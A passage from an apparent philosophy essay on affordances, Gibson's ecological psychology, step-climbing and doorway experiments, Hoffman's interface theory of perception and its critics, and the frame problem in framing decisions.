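His argument about time has a similar gap. The Zoological Institute in Rostock kept ticks alive that had gone without food for eighteen years. He supposed that time stands still for a waiting tick, which must be in a state like sleep, and concluded that there can be no time without a living subject. But eighteen years passed on the keepers' calendar, whether or not time stood still for the tick. Even if the calendar belongs to the keepers' umwelt, as he could reply, their description covers both the tick's wait and their own working lives, and the tick has no comparable description.

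### Gibson's affordances

An umwelt contains actions as well as cues, and Feiten traces this idea through Gestalt psychology to ecological psychology. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, Gibson mostly uses examples to explain what environments offer animals.

His main example is the ground. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but whether the surface affords support depends on their values relative to a particular animal. A pond supports a water bug but not a horse. Similarly, a surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult.

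Gibson wrote that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like", a claim that has caused disagreement ever since. He was clearer that an affordance does not change with the observer's needs. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had held that a postbox invites us to post a letter only when we have one to post. Gibson replied that it always affords posting to anyone who writes letters in a community with a postal system, and that only our attention to it varies.

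Gibson also rejected the idea that animals live in private worlds. He thought the environment existed before animals did, and may still contain ways of life that no animal has taken up. He wrote, "There is only one world, however diverse." Anyone who argues from affordances that each agent has its own reality therefore cannot easily cite Gibson for support.

Gibson's most controversial claim is that animals perceive affordances directly. He held that the light reaching the eye already carries information about what surfaces afford, in patterns that stay constant as the observer moves. On the usual theory, a person first sees a shape and colour and then works out, from memory or inference, that the thing is good for sitting on. Gibson thought that infants notice what an object affords before they notice its colour or form.

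Geometry shows how this could work for the height of a step. On level ground, the horizon lines up with the observer's eye height, so a step that reaches halfway to the horizon is half as high as the observer's eyes. The observer can see the step's height in units of their own body, without knowing it in centimetres.

### Steps and doorways

In 1984, the psychologist William Warren showed short and tall men pictures of stairs with steps of different heights and asked whether they could climb them without using their hands or knees. He calculated each man's leg length by subtracting his sitting height from his standing height, according to the web page *Climbability*. The tall men accepted higher steps than the short men did, but in both groups the highest step they judged climbable was about 0.88 of their own leg length.

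A simple model of the leg gives the same figure. Suppose a man stands on one straight leg, so that his hip is a full leg length *L* above the ground, and puts his other foot on the step with the knee completely folded. That hip is then above the step by only the difference between his lower leg and his thigh, which is about 0.12*L*. The highest step he can manage is therefore

*L* − 0.12*L* = 0.88*L*

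Warren also measured how much energy people used on stairs with different riser heights. They used the least when the risers were about 0.26 of their leg length, and the stairs that people preferred by eye had risers close to this height.

By Warren's ratio, people can climb a step up to 0.88 times their leg length. The limit is 66 centimetres for someone with 75-centimetre legs and about 84 centimetres for someone with 95-centimetre legs, so only the second person can climb a 70-centimetre step. Whether that step is climbable therefore depends on the climber's leg length, which must be more than about 80 centimetres. The risers that would take the least energy to climb also differ, at about 20 centimetres for the first person and 25 for the second.

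In 1987 Warren and Whang ran a similar study with doorways. People walked through gaps between 35 and 70 centimetres wide, in 5-centimetre increments, and turned their shoulders when the gap was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. Someone with 40-centimetre shoulders would turn in any gap under 52 centimetres. This ratio includes a safety margin, so it measures what people choose to do and not the narrowest gap they could get through.

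Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, argue against a sharp line between possible and impossible actions. Researchers have variously put the line at a person's best performance or at success in 50, 67 or 75 per cent of trials, and everyone's performance varies from one trial to the next. Franchak and Adolph instead plot the probability of success at each width, which gives an S-shaped curve. A narrow-shouldered woman had an even chance of walking through a 46.6-centimetre gap without turning, while a broad-shouldered man had an even chance at 55.2 centimetres. By these curves, she would almost always get straight through a 50-centimetre doorway and he almost never would. At 55 centimetres he would succeed about half the time, so the doorway's affordance for him can only be described as a probability.

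Fixed body measurements don't fully determine what an agent can do either. Franchak and Adolph describe a woman who squeezed sideways through doorways every week during her pregnancy. The narrowest gap she could fit through grew until the birth and shrank afterwards, but it was always smaller than the depth of her torso, because she could compress her body. They also pooled data on 178 infants, aged 10 to 18 months, walking down slopes. Age explained 41 per cent of the variation in how steep a slope an infant could walk down, and walking experience explained 60 per cent.

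### Properties, dispositions or relations?

Ecological psychologists disagree less about these measurements than about what they measure. For example, would the 70-centimetre step still afford climbing if everybody with legs longer than 80 centimetres had died?

If affordances are simply properties of the environment, the step still affords climbing, because it hasn't changed. This fits Gibson's remark about ways of life that no animal has taken up. But it is hard to say which property of the step the affordance could be. The step is 70 centimetres high for everybody, but only some people could climb it.

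Turvey's view that affordances are dispositions deals with this better. A disposition is a property that shows itself in the right conditions, as sugar's solubility does in water. The step's disposition to support climbing shows itself when someone with long enough legs comes along. Philosophers have long disagreed about what happens to a disposition if the right conditions never arise. *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances* (Sepúlveda–Pedro, 2021) reviews a book in which the philosopher Manuel Heras-Escribano tries to avoid this problem. An "Aristotelian" says that the disposition isn't real until the conditions are in place, which seems to imply that gold was not malleable before anyone made jewellery. A "Platonist" says that it is real even if the conditions never occur. Heras-Escribano borrows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that dispositions are "inference-tickets".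 On this view, calling the step climbable entitles us to make a prediction about people with long enough legs, even if no such people are left.

Anthony Chemero, a philosopher of cognitive science, holds that affordances are relations between features of the environment and the abilities of organisms. "Climbable" is then what Yudkowsky calls a two-place word, because it describes a step in relation to a climber. If nobody has the ability to climb the step, the affordance doesn't exist.

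The stair experiments are consistent with both Turvey's view that affordances are dispositions and Chemero's view that they are relations. Chemero can say that a person can climb a step when the riser height divided by the person's leg length is below 0.88. Turvey can say that a 70-centimetre step is disposed to be climbable for legs longer than 80 centimetres. On both accounts, the same people can climb the same steps. The experiments do count against treating climbability as a feature of the step alone, and in that respect they support the relational reading of the critique.

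Some researchers think the word "affordance" no longer has an agreed meaning. Borowiecki (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances*, quotes Baggs and Chemero's complaint that "no one knows what affordances are anymore". Writers have extended the term to mental, social, cognitive and "cascading" affordances. Borowiecki also argues that the basic definition is circular, because ecological psychologists explain affordances as possibilities for action, and actions as what makes those possibilities actual, without defining either one independently.

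The argument continued in the comments under *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a post on an ecological psychology blog. The blogger holds that a possibility no animal can perceive is not an affordance, and gives the example of changes in friction, which matter for action but may come without warning. On this view, invisible ice does not afford slipping, even if someone slips on it. A reader objects that this makes the theory true by definition. The reader argues that animals evolved their senses because there were already affordances to perceive, and that they can perceive only some of them.

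The complaint about meaning seems fair to me, but it hardly weakens the experiments, since Warren's ratio stays the same whichever definition we use. The complaint matters more when someone uses the concept to draw a conclusion about reality. If affordances are dispositions, they fit easily into an ordinary picture of the physical world. Jaeger and his colleagues take one side of an unsettled dispute when they call affordances "transjective", and the experiments don't require that choice.

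### Two recent formal versions

Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Logic of Affordances*, set aside the question of what affordances really are and look for a definition that people can calculate with. They replace Chemero's two terms with three, an actor, an object and an environment. If *A*, *O* and *E* are the sets of all the actors, objects and environments in the model, an affordance φ is a set of triples:

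φ ⊆ *A* × *O* × *E*

The affordance of dunking a basketball contains every combination of a player, a ball and a playground in which that player can dunk that ball. Including the playground is useful because even a good player with a good ball can't dunk where there is no hoop.

The model describes each player by height and agility. Two of the players are 181 centimetres tall with professional agility, but only one of them can dunk, perhaps because the other has injured a knee. The description leaves out knees, so it doesn't distinguish the two. Gruszczyński and colleagues therefore define a "rough" affordance with a lower and an upper limit. A triple of player, ball and playground falls within the lower limit if every triple with the same description would allow a dunk, and within the upper limit if at least one would. With a suitable ball and playground, both players fall within the upper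 limit but not the lower one, which means that, based on the description alone, each might be able to dunk.

The kitchen robot had the same problem with chipped plates. The logic can at least mark a description as too coarse to give a definite answer, but it cannot add knees to the list. It starts from a stock of actors, objects, environments and properties that is assumed to be correct. The model would not cover a short player who fetched a ladder unless somebody had already included ladders.

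Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, bring affordances into a theory of decision-making in which people choose the best action they can with limited information and mental effort, and divide them into two kinds. An external affordance is an action that is physically possible for a particular actor, whether or not the actor realises it. An internal affordance is the actor's own estimate, made up of an action, the actor's confidence of succeeding and the predicted value of the result. The person with 75-centimetre legs might be 60 per cent confident of climbing the 70-centimetre step in the normal way, even though that external affordance doesn't exist.

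On this theory, people form their estimates by comparing what they see with past experience or by imagining the movement, and improve them by trial and error. This fits affordances into the optimisation view. Confidence takes the place of the probabilities in the expected-utility formula, predicted value takes the place of *U*, and the actor's body helps determine which actions can succeed.

Liao and Holz also reject direct perception, but their evidence for this is weak. They asked eight people to imagine standing in a room with an egg and to say whether it was breakable. All eight said yes, but six changed their minds when asked to imagine that thick sponge covered the whole room and everyone in it. Liao and Holz conclude that people judge affordances within an internal model of the world. But the participants only imagined the egg, and Gibson's claim is about perceiving things that are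 in front of us.

Another of Liao and Holz's thought experiments raises a problem for their theory. All eight people said they could cross a sturdy plank between two buildings for 100 dollars if there was a safety net. Without the net, and with a drop of several hundred feet, five said they couldn't. Liao and Holz expected the predicted value to fall but people's confidence to stay about the same, since the plank had not changed. The five may have been using "can't" to mean "won't", or people may not keep the two estimates as separate as the theory requires.

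### Facts about pairs

Like the paramecium's thick water, the 70-centimetre step is an obstacle only to somebody trying to get past it, and to that extent the one-world claim needs amending. But the ratios, 0.93 (70/75) for one person and 0.74 (70/95) for the other, are the same whoever measures them. Even someone who can't climb stairs could use a tape measure to work out which of the two can climb the step. The result depends on the climber's body but not on anyone's point of view. Franchak and Adolph describe affordances as the "objective truth" about whether an action is possible, and treat whether anyone perceives them as a separate question.

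As with the hand and the stone, the relation between an agent's abilities and its surroundings is a fact about the world. Skills, injuries and ice make such facts more complicated but no less factual, which seems to me a good reply to anyone who thinks relational properties must be less real than others. Enactivists object that the same facts would hold for a robot to which nothing matters, but that objection is about goals.

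The experiments produced clear numbers partly because the experimenters chose the action in advance. Warren asked about climbing stairs without using hands or knees. The person with 75-centimetre legs could still get onto the step by sitting on it and swinging their legs up, or could use it as a table. Gibson similarly noted that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum. Whether a given body can perform a named action is a matter of fact, but measurements don't determine which actions to name.

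## Whether perception shaped by usefulness also shows the world as it is

Warren could tell how well people judged a step because he knew its height. Many studies of human error likewise compare what people report with what the experimenter knows to be there. Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, object that the experimenter's view is only one among many. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues go further. They argue that natural selection has shaped perception to guide action, and that even space and physical objects, as we perceive them, are nothing like the world as it is. If so, an agent could be very successful without an accurate picture of objective reality.

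### The all-seeing eye

In the 1950s the social scientist Herbert Simon argued that no organism has enough information or computing power to know all its options and always choose the best, as people did in economists' models at the time. He proposed "bounded rationality" instead. In one of his examples, an animal looking for food on a surface sees only a circle around itself and settles for food that is good enough.

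Felin and colleagues reply that although Simon rejected the idea of an omniscient reasoner, he still assumed that perception is omniscient. His model limits the animal's sight to a circle, but inside it the animal takes in the food as a camera would, and the scientist who drew the surface knows where the rest of the food is. Felin and colleagues consider this view of perception mistaken and call it the "all-seeing eye".

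They find the same assumption in the work of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used visual illusions to illustrate errors of judgement. In the Ponzo illusion, two white lines of equal length lie across a picture of railway tracks that run towards the horizon, and the upper line looks longer. In a real scene, the upper line would be longer, because it spans more of the track. People who say it is longer are therefore judging the depicted scene correctly, even though they misjudge the lines as drawn.

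Another of Kahneman's pictures shows two identical grey squares that look different because one has a lighter background. Felin and colleagues claim that nobody can measure colour or luminance objectively, since the light that reaches the eye depends on both the lamp and the surface. This goes too far, because they also say that the two squares have the same luminance, which somebody must have measured. A safer conclusion is that the light from one patch doesn't determine what surface it came from.

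Felin and colleagues' best example is an experiment by Simons and Chabris, in which people watch a film and count the passes between basketball players. Many fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit who walks through the game and thumps their chest. Kahneman concluded that we can be "blind to the obvious". Felin and colleagues regard missing the gorilla as a success, because the experimenters had asked about passes. People looking out for a gorilla would probably lose count. The film also shows the players' hair colour and two large letter S's on the wall, but nobody calls viewers blind for missing those. What is obvious depends on the question the viewer brings to the film, much as an animal's umwelt depends on the animal.

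### Replies to the all-seeing-eye argument

*Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017) collects seven commentaries and a response. The psychologist David Funder points out that a detached observer could look at the gorilla and the passes in turn. Felin and his co-authors must have done something similar to list the things that viewers miss. Funder also fears that their view undermines science, because if stars were only ideas in astronomers' minds, astronomy would become the study of how astronomers think.

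The three authors answer that they never denied that there are facts about the film, but they think there are too many to list. If two players bump into each other, one observer might not notice, and others might see bullying, flirting or an accident. This is a good argument that no description of the scene can be complete, but Funder doesn't need a complete one. The authors also claim that different descriptions can be equally objective and still contradict each other. The example is evidence against this, because if the bump was an accident, the observer who saw bullying was wrong.

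Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who study reasoning, object that some tests of rationality require no view of the outside world. Someone might prefer coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. A trader can swap this person's coffee for milk, the milk for tea, and the tea for coffee, charging 10 pence each time. The person ends up with coffee again and 30 pence less, and the trader can repeat the swaps. Comparing the preferences with each other is enough to find the fault.

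The paper's answer is mostly about markets. Economists joke that there are no 500-dollar bills on the pavement because somebody would already have picked them up, which assumes that everyone recognises a valuable thing on sight. Questioning that assumption may be a fair criticism of some theories of markets, but it doesn't settle whether someone who prefers coffee to tea at breakfast and milk to coffee at bedtime is inconsistent. A better answer would be that somebody has to decide which options count as the same. This person's preferences are consistent because coffee at breakfast and coffee at bedtime are different options.

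Keith Stanovich, who designs tests of rational thinking, doubts that theories of perception matter here. He notes that most people who break a rule of probability or choice in an experiment accept the rule when they see it afterwards, so they fail by their own standard. Barry Schwartz, another contributor to the collection by Chater and colleagues, cites contrary evidence from Frisch, who showed people two versions of a problem, side by side, that they had answered differently. The experimenters regarded the versions as identical, but for virtually every problem most of these people insisted that they were different. People therefore seem to share the experimenter's standard on some problems but not on others.

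Samuel Nordli, Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer study heuristics, simple rules that work well in particular surroundings. They argue that perception only has to be good enough for these rules to work. The ant *Leptothorax albipennis*, for example, cannot directly measure a possible nest site. It lays a scent trail of a fixed length, walks another fixed length on a second visit, and judges the site's size by how often it crosses the trail. Fewer crossings mean a larger site. The ant has no picture of the floor, but its rule works because the number of crossings depends on the real area.

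Felin and his co-authors reply that this takes the cue for granted and doesn't explain why the ant attends to crossings. Nordli and his co-authors had suggested that natural selection can act as the all-seeing eye, since generations of ants have lived or died by such rules. Hoffman tries to work out whether selection would also give animals a true picture of the world.

### Perception as a desktop

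Many vision scientists think our ancestors outcompeted others by seeing the world more accurately, and that we therefore see it more or less as it is. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception*, test this idea by treating perception as a function *P*: *W* → *X* that assigns an experience in *X* to each state of the world in *W*. They classify perceivers by how much of the world's structure this function preserves. A naive realist, in their sense, sees the whole world exactly as it is, and a strong critical realist sees part of it that way. A weak critical realist's experiences needn't resemble anything in the world, but the relations between them match relations in the world. Most vision researchers hold a mixed view, on which shapes exist in the world but colours do not. An interface strategy need only preserve the structure required for assigning probabilities.

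Suppose a territory contains between 0 and 100 units of water, and about 50 is best because an animal can die of thirst or drown. The animal sees only four colours. If it is a weak critical realist, it sees red for the lowest quarter of the range, then yellow, green and blue for the higher quarters. The colours follow the order of the amounts, but yellow and green have the same payoff. If it uses an interface strategy, it sees blue when the amount is close to 50 and red when it is very low or very high. It can then choose the better territory, even though it can't tell a drought from a flood.

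Hoffman and colleagues report many simulations in which such perceivers compete for territories. The standard equation for these games is

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − φ)

where *x*ᵢ is the share of the population using strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ is that strategy's expected payoff and φ is the average payoff. A strategy that earns more than the average spreads. Interface strategies that follow payoffs routinely drove naive and weak critical realists to extinction. The realists had a chance only when the payoff rose or fell steadily with the quantity.

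Another simulation, by Mark, let perception evolve. Robots collected drinks cans on a grid where each square held from 0 to 10 cans. A robot saw each square as red or green, and eleven genes determined the colour for each number of cans, so there were 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible ways of seeing. The payoffs for 0 to 10 cans were 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. After 500 generations, the skilled foragers all saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans in one colour and every other number in the other. The average payoff was 6.6 for squares of the better colour and 0.5 for the rest. Splitting the numbers into 0–5 and 6–10 would be much less useful, because the averages would be 4.8 and 3.8. Hoffman and colleagues say that this split would give no information about payoffs, which is only roughly right.

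The interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a file may be blue, rectangular and in the corner of the screen, while the file is none of these things. Dragging the icon to the bin can still destroy hours of work. In the theory, space and time are our desktop and physical objects are the icons. We should take a snake seriously because picking it up could kill us, but we shouldn't conclude that anything in objective reality is long and brown.

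### How general the result is

Hoffman and colleagues give two reasons to expect payoffs that don't consistently rise or fall as a quantity increases. First, animals need the right amount of many things, such as water and salt. Second, payoffs that do consistently rise or fall are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. For example, nine different payoffs can be matched to nine quantities in 9! = 362,880 orders, and only two of these rise or fall throughout. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, extend this counting argument from orderings to other mathematical structures.

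The first reason is much better than the second, because animals' payoff functions aren't drawn at random from all mathematical functions. Similar quantities tend to have similar payoffs. For example, one more sip of water usually has nearly the same effect as the sip before. Even in Mark's simulation, the payoffs rise steadily to a peak and then fall, so they preserve much of the structure of the quantities.

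*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* presents a theorem comparing two agents with the same sensory evidence. The truth agent works out the most probable state of the world and acts as if it were certain. The fitness agent averages the payoff over all the states consistent with the evidence, weighted by their probability. Suppose that, given the evidence, one pond has a 40 per cent chance of holding 5 units of water, for a payoff of 10, and a 30 per cent chance each of holding 1 unit or 9 units, for a payoff of 1 in either case. A second pond has a certain payoff of 6. The truth agent assumes the first pond holds 5 units and chooses it, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. The fitness agent chooses the second and gets 6. According to the theorem, the fitness agent does consistently better, and its advantage grows with the number of different perceptions available.

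But the truth agent loses because it ignores its own uncertainty. The fitness agent uses the kitchen robot's expected-utility formula, which includes the probabilities of states of the world. The theorem is therefore a better argument against acting on a single best guess than against representing the world at all. Selection might build the right response into an animal without giving it any probabilities, as Hoffman could reply, but such an animal may have trouble when its needs change.

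### Nine quantities and two goals

In a smaller version of Mark's case, a patch contains from 1 to 9 units of some resource, all equally likely, and the payoffs are 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3 and 1 respectively. Two agents can each perceive only two labels. The ordered agent's labels follow the quantity, while the payoff agent's labels follow the payoff.

| Agent | Label | Quantities | Average payoff | Average quantity |
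|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Low | 1–4 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| Ordered | High | 5–9 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Payoff | Good | 3–7 | 8 | 5 |
| Payoff | Bad | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 2 | 5 |

Each agent is offered two random patches and takes the one with the better label, or picks at random if the labels match. The payoff agent earns 6.8 on average and the ordered agent 5.6, so the payoff agent's way of seeing would spread.

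If the goal changes to taking as much as possible, perhaps to store some for the winter, the payoff agent does no better than chance, because both of its labels correspond to an average of 5 units. The ordered agent gets 6.1 units on average.

### Truths about payoffs

On the philosopher Cohen's account in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015), both agents would be seeing truly. To decide whether a perception is true, we first have to know its content, which is what it represents the world as being like. The payoff agent's "good" label represents a patch as paying well, and the patch does pay well. On this account, Hoffman's simulations compare truths about payoffs with truths about quantities, so it is unsurprising that selection favours truths about payoffs.

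Whether perception is accurate in Hoffman and colleagues' examples also depends on what it represents. Dragonflies find water by looking for horizontally polarised light, so they sometimes lay their eggs on shiny tombstones, which reflect the same kind of light. The dragonfly's perception of the tombstone is false if it represents water, but true if it represents horizontally polarised light. Likewise, a blue desktop icon can correctly represent that a file is on the computer, even though the file isn't blue.

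Cohen also objects that Hoffman and colleagues require a true perception to be identical to part of the world. The sentence "snow is white" is true without being cold or white. This is a good point against their strictest definitions, but their weak critical realism requires only that experiences preserve the relations between things, such as the order of quantities. The payoff agent's labels don't preserve that order, whatever we call them.

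Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that fitness and truth are distinct because fitness also depends on the organism, its state and what it is doing. Dung, for example, is valuable to a hungry fly but not to a hungry human. But the value of dung to a fly is a fact about the fly and the dung, just as whether someone can climb a step is a fact about the person and the step. A fly that perceives this value correctly is right about something real, though it may know little else about the dung.

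Cohen's further objection doesn't depend on the meaning of "veridical". The simulations let an agent detect payoffs directly, but real animals have to detect them through other features, as the dragonfly does with polarised light. Selection for finding payoffs therefore also favours detecting those features. He compares the simulations to a contest between ordinary people and people who can run at 100 miles an hour. The faster group would win, but we shouldn't infer that humans can run that fast.

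### What changes when an animal has many goals

The philosopher Manolo Martínez has argued that usefulness itself drives representations towards truth. An agent often has to combine several pieces of information to work out what is useful. For example, the value of a patch may depend on how much water it holds and how thirsty the animal is. An animal that perceives the amount of water can combine it with its current thirst, but a fixed "good" label is based on a particular level of thirst.

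Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, describes a related objection by Barton Anderson. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and salt within limits throughout its life. If it perceives only that something is wrong, it can't tell whether it has too much or too little. The payoff agent has this problem because it labels both 1 and 9 "bad".

Hoffman and Singh asked whether perception would become more accurate if it had to serve many goals. They saw no reason why it should, but left the question open pending detailed models. Berke and colleagues tested this in 2022 by simulating agents that had many tasks but could not change their perception between tasks. Dalla Riva reports that the fittest agents were those that perceived the world accurately.

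In the nine-quantity example, one extra goal may not be enough to favour the ordered agent. If a unit of payoff and a unit of the resource are worth the same, the ordered agent overtakes the payoff agent only when more than about 52 per cent of its choices are about taking the most. A third label makes a bigger difference. An agent that sees 1–2 as low, 3–7 as medium and 8–9 as high has its labels in the right order, and it can match the payoff agent at the first goal by choosing medium. At the second goal it averages 6.2 units, slightly more than the ordered agent.

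Dalla Riva has proved a general version of this result. He represents each task as a function *f* that gives every state of the world a value, and measures how much the difference between two states matters by

σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = E[(*f*(*w*₁) − *f*(*w*₂))²]

where E is the average over all the tasks, weighted by their importance. If the only task is the original one, quantities 1 and 9 both pay 1, so σ² is zero and an agent loses nothing by confusing them. If half of the tasks reward the quantity itself, σ² is ½ × 0² + ½ × 8² = 32. An agent with enough labels must then tell 1 from 9 to estimate the values as accurately as possible. Dalla Riva also shows that, under suitable assumptions about mutation, selection leads a population to the best available way of seeing.

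He calls the outcome "ecological veridicality", meaning that perception keeps the distinctions an animal's tasks require. The proof assumes that perception stays the same from task to task, and an animal with too few labels still has to merge some states that matter. Perception can also lose differences that never affect any task. The result fits the selective reading of the critique, in which animals pick out different parts of one world, better than it fits Hoffman's claim that perception hides the world's structure. Proofs that broadly competent agents must have a world model rely on a similar idea.

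### Does the interface theory undermine its own evidence?

An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) applies the interface theory to science. It describes space, time, physical objects and causality as adaptations of our species rather than insights into reality. But scientists report their observations in these terms, including the observations that make up the evidence for natural selection. The Psychonomic Society post *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* calls the theory self-contradictory.

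One defence is that a person can argue from premises they don't accept. The fitness-beats-truth theorem assumes that perception involves working out the state of an objective world, and is meant to show that evolution wouldn't favour this. At most, such an argument shows that the usual view of perception, evolutionary theory and certain assumptions about payoffs can't all be true. We could resolve the conflict by rejecting any of the three, so the argument doesn't show that the interface theory is true.

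A second defence is that the equation for evolutionary games contains only strategies, population shares and payoffs, so it could hold even if bodies and space were icons. However, Hoffman needs evidence that human perception came from such a process, and that evidence comes from observing parents, offspring and fossils. If these observations are good enough to establish who descended from whom, perception gets at least some of the world's structure right.

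The examples of faulty perception raise the same difficulty. Male jewel beetles ignored females and swarmed over discarded beer bottles of a similar brown colour. A biologist who calls this a mistake must be able to tell the bottles from the females. Hoffman and colleagues compare their theory to the discovery that the Earth moves even though it seems still. Astronomers corrected that impression with other observations, so the comparison supports the idea that some perceptions can correct others.

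They also say that natural selection has shaped our cognition as well as our perception. If that were a reason to doubt perception, it would also be a reason to doubt the reasoning behind the theorem, unless they can explain why mathematics is different.

The charge of self-contradiction therefore succeeds against the claim that nothing we perceive reflects the structure of reality, but not against the more modest claim that we miss whatever made no difference to our ancestors. Human eyes, for example, respond only to wavelengths between about 390 and 700 nanometres, but physicists know about the rest of the spectrum through instruments whose readings people can see.

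## Whether framing a problem can itself be optimisation

An agent whose perception serves many tasks perceives more distinctions than it needs for any one of them. The kitchen robot's camera might register the colour of the curtains and the position of the dog as well as the state of the plates, and something has to determine which of these matter for the task. Jaeger and colleagues call this the problem of relevance. They argue that optimisation can't solve it, because an agent can start optimising only after it has framed its problem. They also argue that no algorithm could fully do what organisms do when they frame a problem. This second claim is about machines, and it could be false even if framing isn't optimisation.

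### Small worlds and the frame problem

In 1954 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, illustrated his method with a cook making an omelette. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Suppose an omelette is worth the number of eggs in it, having to wash the saucer is as bad as losing half an egg, and the sixth egg has a one in five chance of being rotten. Using the bowl is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 eggs on average, because a rotten egg ruins the other five. Using the saucer is worth 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3, and throwing the egg away is worth 5, so the cook should use the saucer.

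Savage called a simplified situation like this a small world. Someone has listed all its options and outcomes in advance, so the best choice can be calculated. The calculation leaves out anything not on the list, such as a guest's egg allergy or the option of making pancakes. A large world has no such list. Savage thought it would be ridiculous to plan a whole life as if it were a small world, and Jaeger and colleagues hold that organisms always live in large worlds.

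The frame problem began as a technical difficulty in logic. In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe the effects of actions in a form a program could reason about. If a robot puts a plate in the cupboard, the plate has a new position, but logic alone doesn't guarantee that the plate is still white or that the dog is still asleep. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need nearly 50,000 statements, each saying that a particular action doesn't change a particular fact. Logicians later found ways to replace most of these with a general rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

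Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how an agent knows what to consider at all. Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot works out the side effects of its actions, but its bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

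### The regress argument

Jaeger and colleagues build on a 2012 paper by the psychologist John Vervaeke, who is one of them, and others. That paper gave the name "relevance realization" to the process of picking out what matters. The argument starts from the standard account of problem solving by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in which a problem consists of a starting state, a goal, a set of permitted actions and some constraints. Step by step, it runs as follows:

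1. Optimising requires a search space, which is a set of options and outcomes to compare.
2. A large world doesn't supply one. Indefinitely many features might matter, and relevant features have no property in common that marks them out.
3. The agent therefore has to settle on a search space before it can optimise.
4. If it did this by optimising, it would need a further search space, made up of possible search spaces.
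5. Settling on that one would be another problem of the same kind, and so on without end.
6. Organisms do manage to frame their problems, so they can't be doing it by optimisation alone.
7. Algorithms always work inside a frame that someone has already given them, so what organisms do isn't algorithmic.

The further search space in step 4 is also much larger than the original. Even if a kitchen had only ten distinguishable situations, there would be 115,975 ways to sort them into groups whose members are treated alike.

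Simon proposed using heuristics to deal with enormous search spaces. Jaeger and colleagues reply that an agent must already have picked out the relevant features of its situation before it can recognise which heuristic suits it. Felin and his co-authors raised a similar objection about the ant that measures its nest by counting crossings.

Steps 1 to 6 are about optimisation, but step 7 is about algorithms, and many algorithms don't optimise anything. A thermostat program that turns on the heating below 18 degrees, for example, doesn't compare alternatives. If an agent's first frame came from a fixed rule like this, the regress would stop and the process would still be entirely algorithmic. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a regress of the same form against the idea that every intelligent act needs a prior act of intelligent planning. He concluded that some intelligent acts need no prior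 planning, which is a much weaker conclusion than step 7.

### Evolution and learning as stopping points

The tick inherited its three cues through natural selection, so no one selected its frame by comparing alternatives. Jaeger and colleagues accept a similar explanation for bacteria. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from toxins can tell good from bad because of trial and error over countless generations, and they count this as a basic form of relevance realization. Their account therefore allows an organism to inherit its frame.

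They would add that evolution is not a search through a fixed space either. Each new kind of organism creates opportunities that did not exist before, so nobody could list all the possibilities at the start. This may well be true, but natural selection works without such a list. Mutations happen, and some of the organisms that carry them have more offspring. If optimisation is any process that pushes towards outcomes that rank higher by some standard, natural selection can be optimisation even if nobody has specified a search space. Step 1, the weakest of the first six steps, holds for textbook problems and for calculating a score in bits, but not for optimisation in this broad sense.

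Inherited frames suit the conditions in which they evolved, but an animal may face new conditions, and natural selection is too slow to help it. It has to learn new frames, which it can do without surveying every possible one. Suppose the kitchen robot treats all plates alike and predicts that they will survive the dishwasher, but 5 in 100 break. It has a built-in rule that when a prediction fails, it should look for a difference between the failures and the successes. In its camera images, 10 of the plates have irregular edges, and 4 of those broke, compared with 1 of the other 90. From then on it distinguishes chipped plates from whole ones. The robot has added a distinction to its state space in response to a failed prediction, without having to choose the rule that made it look for one.

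Vervaeke's own theory is fairly similar to this. In it, an agent has competing strategies, such as exploring and exploiting, or focusing and diversifying, and gives more resources to whichever is working. Jaeger and colleagues admit that this version is still computational, and so are the formal versions of predictive processing, in which an agent keeps adjusting its expectations to reduce its errors. Their main complaint, which is separate from the regress, is that both take the agent's goals for granted, when in their view goals come from an organism's need to maintain itself.

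They also compare relevance to fitness. No trait makes an organism fit in every environment, and no feature is relevant in every situation, so they think there can't be a universal theory of relevance. But biologists explain fitness by a general process, natural selection, without listing traits that are always fit. The comparison suggests that relevance might have a general mechanism too. Programmers have written evolutionary algorithms for decades, so the comparison gives no reason to think that a program couldn't use this mechanism.

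### The uses of a screwdriver

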